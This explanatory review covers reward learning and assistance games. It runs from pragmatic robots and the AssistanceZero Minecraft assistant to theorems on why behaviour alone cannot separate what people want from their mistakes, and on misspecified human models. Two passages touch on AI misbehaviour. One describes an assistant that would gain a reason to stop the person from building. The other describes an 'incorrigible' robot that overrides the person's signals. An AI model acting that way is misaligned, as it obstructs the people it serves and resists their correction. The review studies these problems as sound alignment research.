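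Data from 60 people in a grid world supported this. Surprisingly, even when people had been told that a learner would see their demonstrations, the literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately than the pragmatic one, though the difference wasn't significant. Part of the reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people who had been asked to teach.

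### One round of reasoning

Fisac and Elle Lazarski make the case for the pragmatic robot again in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published in July 2026. Their construction begins with a person who acts alone and adds three players, each of whom responds to the one before:

- H0 is a person who follows the Boltzmann formula as if there were no robot.
- R1 is a robot that assumes it is watching H0.
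- H2 is a person who expects to work with R1 and takes its reaction into account.
- R3 is a robot that assumes it is watching H2. This is the robot a designer would build.

They test it on a Tetris-like building task. Two blocks already stand in a stack, and the person and the robot each add one. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

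Suppose the person wants the low shape, but R1 gives it a probability b of only 0.2. She places her block at the side. H0 would always do this for the low shape and half the time for the tall one, so R1 raises the low shape's probability to 2b/(1 + b), or one third. It still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. If she had started with the top, R1 would have added the side. Whenever b is below one third, R1 completes the tall shape whatever she does, and making H0 more rational doesn't help. The paper calls R1 incorrigible in this sense.

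H2 breaks the tie. If she wants the tall shape, placing her block on top is slightly safer than placing it at the side, because it makes R1 certain of her goal. Placing it at the side can therefore signal that she wants the low shape. As H2 approaches perfect rationality, R3 becomes certain of her goal after one action, from any starting belief that doesn't rule that goal out.

The general theorem covers games in which H2's best actions for different goals never overlap and signalling a goal loses no reward. In these games, one round of this reasoning earns the pair the same reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. An algorithm can check the conditions in time proportional to the number of goals and actions. In other games, a single action may fit several goals, and the guarantee no longer holds.

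The tests are calculations on the two-shape example, with no human participants. They also show that the result can require the person to be very rational. If R1 is nearly noise-free and initially gives her goal a very low probability, H2 has only a tiny advantage to exploit, and her rationality has to grow exponentially to use it. The paper responds to Milli and Dragan's warning by arguing that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do. This benefits someone who knows the convention, but a literal person who wants the tall shape will put her block at the side half the time, and R3 will then confidently build the wrong shape.

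### The Minecraft building game

All of these games have a handful of goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the approach works in a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a person and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the person sees the blueprint. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns one point, and doing it incorrectly loses one. The houses come from an existing dataset, and the team set some aside for testing.

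The team first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but the best version built only 7% of the house and the basic one built nothing. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so early training mostly teaches it to leave blocks alone. One fix they tried was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. They note that this could be dangerous, because it gives the assistant a reason to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

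AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and can see who is winning. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are right, so its neural network has to predict both. The network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

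- The policy head suggests promising actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The reward head gives a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts the person's next move.

To choose an action, the program builds a tree of possible futures. It picks an assistant action that looks good or that it has rarely tried, draws a human reply from the human-action head, and averages the result's score over the possible houses predicted by the reward head. When it reaches a new position, it uses the value head to estimate the remaining reward and passes that estimate back up the tree. After many simulations, it favors the actions it has explored most. Training adjusts the four heads to match the search results, the rewards received, the true house and the person's real moves.

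With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had learned to act as well without it.

### Which model of the person made the best assistant

The simulated person matters as much as the algorithm, because the assistant learns to help whoever it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned by reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently, and one of these approximates the Boltzmann model. Three imitated recordings of five people over 18 building sessions, using the sessions with a human helper, those without, or both. Another three used a method called piKL, which combines imitation with a search for reward. The table shows the versions trained on all the recordings:

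| Model of the person | Prediction error on real people's actions (cross-entropy) | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The near-optimal builders were far too fast and predicted people badly. The imitators predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated until they fell well behind real builders. The piKL models predicted almost as well and worked at a human pace. They also produced the best assistants when the team tested each assistant with every other simulated person. Milli and Dragan had already proved that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring what someone wants.

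Using piKL to simulate the person, the team compared AssistanceZero with two substitutes for the way companies train chatbots. One predicted what a builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool does, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on recordings of an expert helper. These two models built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house. AssistanceZero built 26% and saved the simulated person about 65 of 245 actions. The team did not run full RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge a single action, such as a step to the left, in isolation. So the experiment doesn't settle whether assistance games beat RLHF.

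Real people then built the same house several times, alone and with different helpers. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the fine-tuned one 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When it had built walls too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

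### How rational the person has to be

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, dropped another assumption, that the person knows exactly what the robot believes. Their simulated human estimates the robot's beliefs from its actions and teaches accordingly. They varied this human's β in a 500-step cooking game.

At β = 0.5 her actions were so random that the robot's beliefs never settled. At higher values, her estimate of the robot's beliefs came to match its actual beliefs, after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. But the robot ended up more confident of her true preference at β = 5 than at β = 10. The authors suggest that a highly rational person takes fewer actions that teach the robot about her preference.

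The lower limit is easy to believe, since random actions carry no information. The evidence for the upper limit comes from only ten simulated runs in each of four settings, and it conflicts with the cooking results of Fisac and colleagues, where perfect rationality led to perfect success. The difference may be due to what the person knows about the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found a similar peak when varying how rational the robot assumes the person to be. If the robot expects flawless behaviour, many different goals would lead to the same path, and she has no way to show it which one she means.

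### From blocks to language

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the same approach could train a chatbot. The chatbot's messages would be the actions, and the goals would come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was done. However, two things that Minecraft provided are much harder to get for a chatbot.

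One is a prior over goals. An assistant can learn from a dataset of houses what houses tend to look like, but no such dataset covers everything people might ask for. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose possible goals during the conversation, discard those that no longer fit and rank the rest. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, by Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), does something similar, then considers how the user might answer a possible question to judge whether the improvement from asking would outweigh the bother. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It asked less when users could easily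 correct an answer afterwards. The weakness is that a goal the language model never proposes gets no probability.

The other is a good model of the person. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models as users and name tests with real people as the next step. The results of those tests may well differ. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 real ones and found the simulated users too cooperative, too uniform and too generous in their ratings, which made assistants look more successful than they were. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) attributes the problem to training, because developers train these models to be ideal assistants, while real users are often vague and inconsistent. A model trained to imitate users came closer to the indirect way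 people phrase requests.

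## Telling wants from mistakes: why behaviour alone cannot do it

The assistants described so far all depend on a model of the person, which their designers have to supply and which never quite matches real people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such a model, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to work out both what people want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

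A woman buys a packet of cigarettes every morning. She may enjoy smoking and accept the risk, or she may want to quit but give in whenever she passes the shop. Her purchases are the same in both cases, but a good assistant would fetch the cigarettes in the first case and suggest a route to work that avoids the shop in the second.

### Wants, planners and behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her skill, false beliefs and biases. The Boltzmann formula, for example, is a planner. Her behaviour is the policy

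π = p(R)

and the learner sees only π. It has to find a pair (p, R) that produces π before it can act on R.

This problem is separate from a shortage of data, because it remains even if the learner already knows what she would do in every situation. That knowledge can include what she would reply if asked whether she wants to quit, because an answer is also an action. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is still a planner p such that p(R) = π.

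Any reward function R is compatible with behaviour π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π for every R. For example, if the planner produces cigarette buying whatever the reward function, then buying cigarettes is consistent with loving smoking, hating smoking or loving opera.

Bayes' rule offers no way round this. The probability of her behaviour given her wants is an average over planners,

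P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

so the learner needs P(p), a prior belief about how people plan, before it can learn anything about R. Some other ambiguities in reward learning are milder. If two goals would lead a perfectly rational person to the same action, a learner can tell them apart by watching her in other environments. Watching an irrational person in more environments may not help at all.

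### How bad the wrong guess can be

A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). The bound is that, whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function that fits the evidence gives that policy at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

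If a reward function R fits the evidence, so does −R. Suppose R is the one with the widest gap between its best policy, worth M, and its worst, worth m, and the AI follows a policy worth V under R. If R is the person's true reward function, the AI loses M − V. If −R is the true one, the best policy is worth −m and the AI gets −V, so it loses V − m. The two losses add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. For example, if the best policy is worth 100 and the worst 0, no policy can guarantee a loss below 50. This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, so it doesn't predict how badly a real system would do.

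### Five explanations of one habit

The obvious reply is that a planner that buys cigarettes regardless is silly, and that a learner should prefer a more natural explanation. Machine learning usually handles such problems with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. But some of the silliest explanations are also among the simplest. The first three rows below are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs:

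| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant with this reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Preserve all her habits |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Make her do anything else |
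| Sensible: gives too much weight to immediate pleasure | Health matters more than the pleasure of smoking | Help her quit |
| Sign-flipped: the sensible planner, working against its reward | The sensible reward function with every sign reversed | Damage her health |

All five predict her behaviour perfectly. The last does so because the negative of a planner is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore reverses the sign twice, which gives p(R).

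They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns the shortest program for any pair that fits into a program for her behaviour π. A few more instructions turn that into a program for any of the degenerate pairs, such as the one with "reward 1 if the action matches π, otherwise 0". So if the shortest pair takes a million bits and these additions take a hundred, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The sign-flipped pair adds only two minus signs to the sensible one.

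Even a few bits can matter, because a common prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. A pair that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. But the theorem does not imply that the sensible pair is shorter than its twin, and a planner that minimises discomfort is about as easy to write down as one that maximises comfort.

Adding running time to the measure of complexity doesn't remove the problem, since the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the behaviour it copies. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone doesn't remove it either, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost trivial. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could then use one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

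### Which parts are proved

The claim that any reward function fits any behaviour is fully proved, but the results about simplicity depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an extremely long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can carry out the operations described above. Ordinary languages meet this condition, but nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language.

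They only conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the shortest one. They point out that a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Finally, centuries of work on human rationality have not produced a simple formula.

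These reasons show that the sensible pair is complicated, but the shortest pair might be just as complicated. Human behaviour comes from a complicated brain, and the sensible pair might be the most compact way to generate it. The argument would also seem to count against using simplicity to find physical laws, because someone could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and one law listing everything that happened. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

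This objection weakens the case against Occam's razor but does not show that the razor works. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, its sign-flipped version would be about as short, and this result does not depend on the conjecture.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The result shows that no method can reliably find a person's reward function using only her behaviour and a general preference for simplicity. A machine can still predict what she will do, since every pair that fits her behaviour makes the same predictions. The result also does not rule out methods that use evidence from inside her head or further assumptions about how people plan or what they want.

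Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the use of inside evidence with a poker player, Alice, whose hand only one other hand could beat. Her opponent Bob has been betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Her action is the same either way, but the first decision procedure uses the cards and the second uses Bob's behaviour. Someone who could read the procedure could tell which one she was following, provided they knew what each quantity in it stood for, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

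The other option is a normative assumption, which Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* describes as an assumption that distinguishes between pairs that produce the same behaviour. An example is "stated regret is accurate". If the smoker says every evening that she wishes she hadn't smoked, a learner with this assumption can reject the explanation that she is content. Without it, her statement is just one more action for the learner to explain. The assumption can be wrong, since people sometimes lie or say what others want to hear.

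### Writing particular biases into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds two common kinds of error into the planner: false beliefs and inconsistency over time. It models the inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how impatient the person is.

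Suppose k is 1, a cigarette is worth 6 to the smoker when she smokes it, and abstaining brings a benefit worth 10 a day later. The evening before, the cigarette is one day away and counts for 3, while the benefit of abstaining is two days away and counts for 3.3, so she plans to abstain. The next morning the cigarette counts for 6 and abstaining for 5, so she smokes. A learner that assumes random errors would infer from her daily smoking that she prefers to smoke, while one with the hyperbolic model can infer that she would rather not smoke.

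The model also distinguishes a naive smoker, who walks past the shop without foreseeing that he will give in, from a sophisticated one, who foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a simulated person ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a detour that avoided a donut shop. From these three trips, the model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. With a model that left out time inconsistency, the inference was that she preferred donuts and that the detour was noise.

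Other explanations may fit equally well. If there is a closed noodle shop along the detour, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The model can include this explanation too, because it infers beliefs, biases and preferences together.

Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. More importantly, the experiment tested whether the model matches human judgement, not whether either is correct. Evans and colleagues name a better standard as a priority for later work.

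More recent work has extended the approach to other limitations. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes apparently irrational behaviour to imperfect memory and infers the details of that memory from what the person does. It assumes that both the person and the learner know how their environment works, and it acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple for real people.

In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can even help a learner that knows about it. In one example, a far-sighted driver makes the same manoeuvre whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so her behaviour reveals her preference. The benefit depends on specifying the right bias. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement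 Learning*, mainly study how closely the specification must match the person.

### Learning the biases from data

Psychologists have described many biases and probably missed others, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself (*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, 2019). They trained a neural network to turn reward functions into behaviour, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce what a person did.

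To get around the theorem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also made one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, so that it could learn the person's errors from those tasks. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to plan optimally and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

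They tested both versions on twelve kinds of simulated people in small grid worlds, including short-sighted, overconfident and time-inconsistent ones. The table shows how much of the possible reward an AI would earn by pursuing the reward function it had inferred:

| What the learner assumed | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person follows the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
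| Same planner across tasks, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Same planner across tasks, person close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Same planner across tasks, nothing further | 2.6% |

The last row nearly demonstrates the theorem. When the network did not start from optimal planning, it learned almost nothing about rewards, yet it predicted behaviour better. When the simulated person was optimal, it predicted 72% of her actions in new grid worlds, compared with 64% for the version that started from optimal planning. A developer who checked only the predictions would have chosen the model that was useless for inferring rewards.

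Learning the planner also had a drawback, because the neural network planned imperfectly. When the person was optimal, a learner with an exact planning formula recovered 98% of the reward, while one that learned the planner from known rewards recovered 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases gained less than this loss, and recommended a compromise between learning everything and specifying everything.

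Later work reduced the loss by leaving out the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards were known. On the same grid-world test, it came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person. It also worked when the behaviour was only a gesture. After seeing a robot arm reach towards a target without picking anything up, the system inferred a reward function. A robot trained on that function moved the object 82% of the way to the target, compared with 90% for training on the true reward.

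With enough data and a flexible enough network, this method provably does as well as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that new behaviour is of the same kind as the training behaviour. The method also needs someone to supply the true rewards, which are automatically available in a simulator but not for real people. Chan and colleagues point out that an experimenter collecting pairs of behaviour and reward from real people would first have to work out those people's rewards, and any wrong assumption about their biases would end up in the data. With real people, the method therefore still depends on a normative assumption, which is made when the behaviour is labelled with rewards.

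### Borrowing people's judgements of each other

People often infer each other's wants correctly from behaviour, which seems to contradict the theorem. Armstrong argues in *Is my result wrong* that they can do this because evolution gave them similar ways of interpreting one another. Two observers tend to agree about what a third person wants, and she tends to agree with them, because all three make the same normative assumptions, which they did not have to learn from behaviour alone.

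The problem feels easier than it is because people use their own judgement to fill in what others want. A programmer building a clickbait detector collects examples and adjusts the system until its results look right to her. She is relying on her own sense of which articles people click on but don't really want to read. Armstrong doesn't object to this, but he expects such judgements to fail in unfamiliar situations and to vary between cultures. Americans, for example, tend to explain an action by the person's character, while Indians tend to give more weight to the circumstances.

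Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people judge each other's choices, so they might supply these assumptions without anyone having to write them down. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested this for cognitive biases. A language model reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a bias. The reward model then gives that comparison its own rationality parameter,

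β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for instance, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The reward model almost ignores the suspicious choice.

One of their test questions describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely because it is a special case of the first. The team built training data from thousands of questions on 29 biases, with the biased answer preferred three times out of four. A model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before any training on these comparisons, 1.8% after ordinary training with β fixed at 1, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β.

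The improvement depended on whether the judge recognised the bias. The rate of unbiased answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, but hardly changed for the four where it did little better than guessing. For some biases the judge consistently mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one. The researchers corrected this by reversing its scores, using 20 labelled examples for each bias. They therefore still needed human judgements to settle which answer was biased, a question that behaviour and simplicity leave open.

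The method also needs some sound choices to learn from. It can reduce the weight of a biased choice to almost nothing, but it can't count that choice as evidence for the opposite preference, because β never falls below 0. When the biased answer won five times out of six, the rate of unbiased answers fell to 53.5%. If everyone made the same mistake every time, even a perfect judge would leave the reward model with almost no usable data.

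The datasets defined the unbiased answers in advance, and the researchers simulated the biased annotators. Horter and colleagues recognise that overriding people's stated choices risks paternalism, and defend doing so only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is convincing in the Linda problem, because probability theory determines which answer is wrong. It is much weaker for the smoker, because a judge can label her purchases a mistake only by assuming that she wants to quit.

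## When the model of the person is wrong: theorems and experiments

Behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make, so a learner has to assume a model of how people behave, and no model matches them exactly. A slightly wrong model would be tolerable if it led to only slightly wrong conclusions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors in the model leave the conclusions sound.

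### When a model counts as robust

In their framework, a human model is a function f that turns a reward function into a policy. The person has a true reward function R*, and her behaviour follows from it by some other function g, which the learner does not know. The learner observes her complete policy, as if it had unlimited data, and looks for a reward function R′ that would produce the same policy under its own model:

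f(R′) = g(R*)

If f and g differ, the model is misspecified. It is robust to g if every R′ that solves the equation is close enough to R*, whatever R* is.

Even a correct model of the person can leave several candidate reward functions. Skalse and Abate define a model's ambiguity as the way it groups reward functions that lead to the same policy. The learner cannot distinguish functions in the same group, however much behaviour it observes, so the model is useful only if those functions agree on whatever the learner needs to know.

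The weaker standard for "close enough" is that R′ and R* have the same best policies. The stronger one is that they rank all policies in the same order, which matters when an AI can't carry out the best policy and has to settle for another. Ranking policies correctly is harder than ranking outcomes, because a policy can involve chance. If someone values tea at 3, coffee at 2 and water at 0, she prefers coffee to a coin flip between tea and water, which is worth 1.5. A learner that puts coffee at 1 has the drinks in the right order but would choose the coin flip over coffee.

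### Three models of the person

Skalse and Abate compare the three models that most inverse reinforcement learning relies on. Under perfect optimality, the person takes only the best actions. Under Boltzmann rationality, her probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value, which is the total reward she can expect if she takes it and then acts perfectly. Under maximal causal entropy, she maximises her reward plus α times the entropy of her choices, a measure of how random they are.

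The entropy bonus makes a person favor plans in which a mistake would do little harm. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train although a route with changes would be slightly faster. Suppose, for illustration, that on either route she has one more choice to make between two actions. On the direct train, both are worth 4.8. On the other route, going to the right platform is worth 5 and going to the wrong one is worth 0. A Boltzmann traveller with β = 1 compares only the best outcomes, 5 and 4.8, and takes the direct train 45% of the time. A traveller who follows the entropy model with α = 1 takes it 62% of the time, because both actions available on that train are equally good.

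A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude from the 62% that the direct train earns more reward. Both models describe someone who is nearly optimal and somewhat noisy, but confusing them is enough to make the learner misidentify the best policy.

### What each model tolerates

| Model the learner assumes | Errors it tolerates if the aim is the full ordering of policies | Errors it tolerates if the aim is only the best policies |
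|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None, and it can't recover the ordering even from a perfect person | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong β | Any mistakes, as long as she takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Maximal causal entropy | A wrong α | Some others, with no simple description |

These conditions are exact, so any error outside them will mislead the learner for at least one reward function.

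The optimality model fails so easily because it ignores habit and accident. If two actions are equally good and the person always takes the same one, the learner concludes that the other is worse. A person who always acts optimally also reveals nothing about how the suboptimal actions compare with each other, since she never takes them.

A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can tolerate much more error in the model if it only needs to identify the best policies. Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 1, and a person picks them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. No value of β produces this pattern from those rewards. The learner still identifies the best option, because the person picks it most often, but it wrongly ranks the worst option above the middle one.

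A wrong β leaves the full ordering of her preferences intact because the error only rescales her inferred rewards. It still matters when a system combines types of feedback with different noise levels. The theorem also requires her β to be the same in every situation. If she chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home, a learner with a single β will mistake her carelessness for indifference and underestimate how strongly she wants things at home.

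### How a small error becomes a large one

A Boltzmann or entropy model also needs a discount factor for later rewards and a description of how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate proved that if either is wrong, the learner can't be sure of recovering the best policies exactly. Their proof left open whether a small error in either would cause only a small error in the reward function.

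Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. They measured the distance between two reward functions, which is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that an AI that optimises the inferred reward function loses only a small share of the reward at stake. They proved that with any error in the discount factor or the description of the environment, however small, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed.

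Their example for the discount factor is a person who can go straight to her destination or stop on the way. Stopping gives her 99 now and takes away 100 at the next step. Her discount factor is 0.99, so the two cancel out (99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0). She also likes the stop for its own sake, by 0.5, so with β = 1 she stops 62% of the time. Suppose a learner is given the 99 and the 100 but assumes a discount factor of 0.98. It then calculates that the stop is worth 99 − 0.98 × 100 = 1 apart from any liking for it, which would lead her to stop 73% of the time. To fit the observed 62%, it infers that she dislikes the stop by 0.5.

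An error of 0.01 in the discount factor turned a liking into an equally strong dislike. If the stop brought 990 and then took away 1,000, the error in her inferred liking would be ten times as large. So no discount error is small enough to be safe for every reward function. This matters because, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. People may not even use a constant discount factor, as in the earlier example of the smoker with hyperbolic discounting.

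For the environment, they describe a grid with slippery ground, where a step to the right is equally likely to end straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these results, while another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the rewards for moving left mirror these, a learner could not distinguish the two functions by watching someone on slippery ground. On firm ground, however, one rewards moving right and the other penalises it. Even a learner with a perfect human model would have this problem. Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity left by the standard models is harmless as long as the AI acts in the environment where it observed the person, but the inferred rewards are not guaranteed to carry over to a new one.

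A slight error in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. At β = 1, someone who prefers A by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.01 picks A 49.75% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible in any model where behaviour varies smoothly with reward. However, their distance measure does not account for how much the person cares, so it counts the reversal as the worst possible error, even though she would lose almost nothing in this example.

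All of these theorems concern the worst case, so a model counts as not robust if it fails for a single reward function, even if it works for nearly all others. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that a learner might avoid some of the results by considering only plausible reward functions, such as simple ones. It is difficult to make sure that the true reward function is among them.

### Simulated people with known biases

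Chan and colleagues measured how much a wrong model matters in more ordinary cases. They started from the standard formula for planning, in which the value V of a situation s is

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

Here a is an action, s′ is a situation it may lead to, and P is the probability of getting there. A rational planner picks the action that achieves the maximum. The researchers created biased planners by changing one part of the formula at a time:

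| Bias | Change to the formula |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | A weighted average that favors good actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | The likeliest outcomes look more certain than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes look more likely, or less likely, than they are |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than gains of the same size |
| Extremal | Only the best moment counts, not the total |
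| Short-sightedness | Later rewards count for too little, or planning stops after a few steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The value of a reward drops steeply at first and more slowly later |

They tested the planners in 20 randomly generated environments with ten states each, on a 5 × 5 grid of ice with holes in it, and in a driving simulator. The learner used Bayes' rule, and its score depended on the probability it gave to the true reward function.

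For every type of bias except loss aversion, there was some setting at which a learner that knew the bias learned more than it could from a rational person. The driving task, for example, had four possible reward functions, so guessing would give the true one a probability of 25%. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the learner gave it about the same probability. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead raised this to about 50%, because her manoeuvres depended more on what she wanted.

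Chan and colleagues explain the effect in terms of mutual information, which measures how much a person's policy reveals about her reward function. A rational person who prefers A to B always picks A, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how strongly she prefers A. They prove that in some problems Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals everything about the reward function, while rational behaviour reveals nothing about it. This is also why the optimality model could not recover the ordering of policies.

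The benefit disappeared when the learner had the wrong model of the person. If it assumed Boltzmann noise and the person had some other bias, it often did worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. On the grid, for instance, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because a larger one is further away than she plans ahead. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise takes this as evidence that the nearby reward is about as good as the distant one.

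The model did not have to be exact. In many cases the learner did much better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the severity wrong. It also did better when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as heavy discounting for a person who in fact planned only a few steps ahead.

This result and the theorem that even the smallest discount error can be ruinous can both hold, because they cover different sets of reward functions. In the random environments, the learner chose from 64 reward functions, each made up of three numbers with four possible values each. With so few candidates, the true one will usually still fit best when the discount factor is slightly wrong. The theorem allows any reward function, including ones with large gains and losses that almost cancel out. Real preferences probably lie somewhere between the two. A mortgage,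 for example, is a large gain followed by large payments, so a learner with a slightly wrong discount factor could easily misread why someone took one out.

### Options the person did not have

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) call this problem choice-set misspecification, and Skalse and Abate cite their finding that it can be catastrophic.

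Suppose a commuter takes the bus ten days in a row because her train line is closed. A learner that doesn't know about the closure assumes she could have taken the train. With β = 1 and even starting odds between "prefers the bus by 1" and "prefers the train by 1", each trip multiplies the odds in favor of the bus by 2.7. After ten trips the odds are about 22,000 to 1, although the trips give no information about which she prefers. The learner could make this mistake even with the right formula and the right β.

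### False beliefs in real people

People can also be wrong about their environment, so their feedback reflects the world as they imagine it. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 participants, mostly undergraduates. Participants helped an elf plan a walk across a grid full of holes to fetch a cookie. They never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they could not learn from the results.

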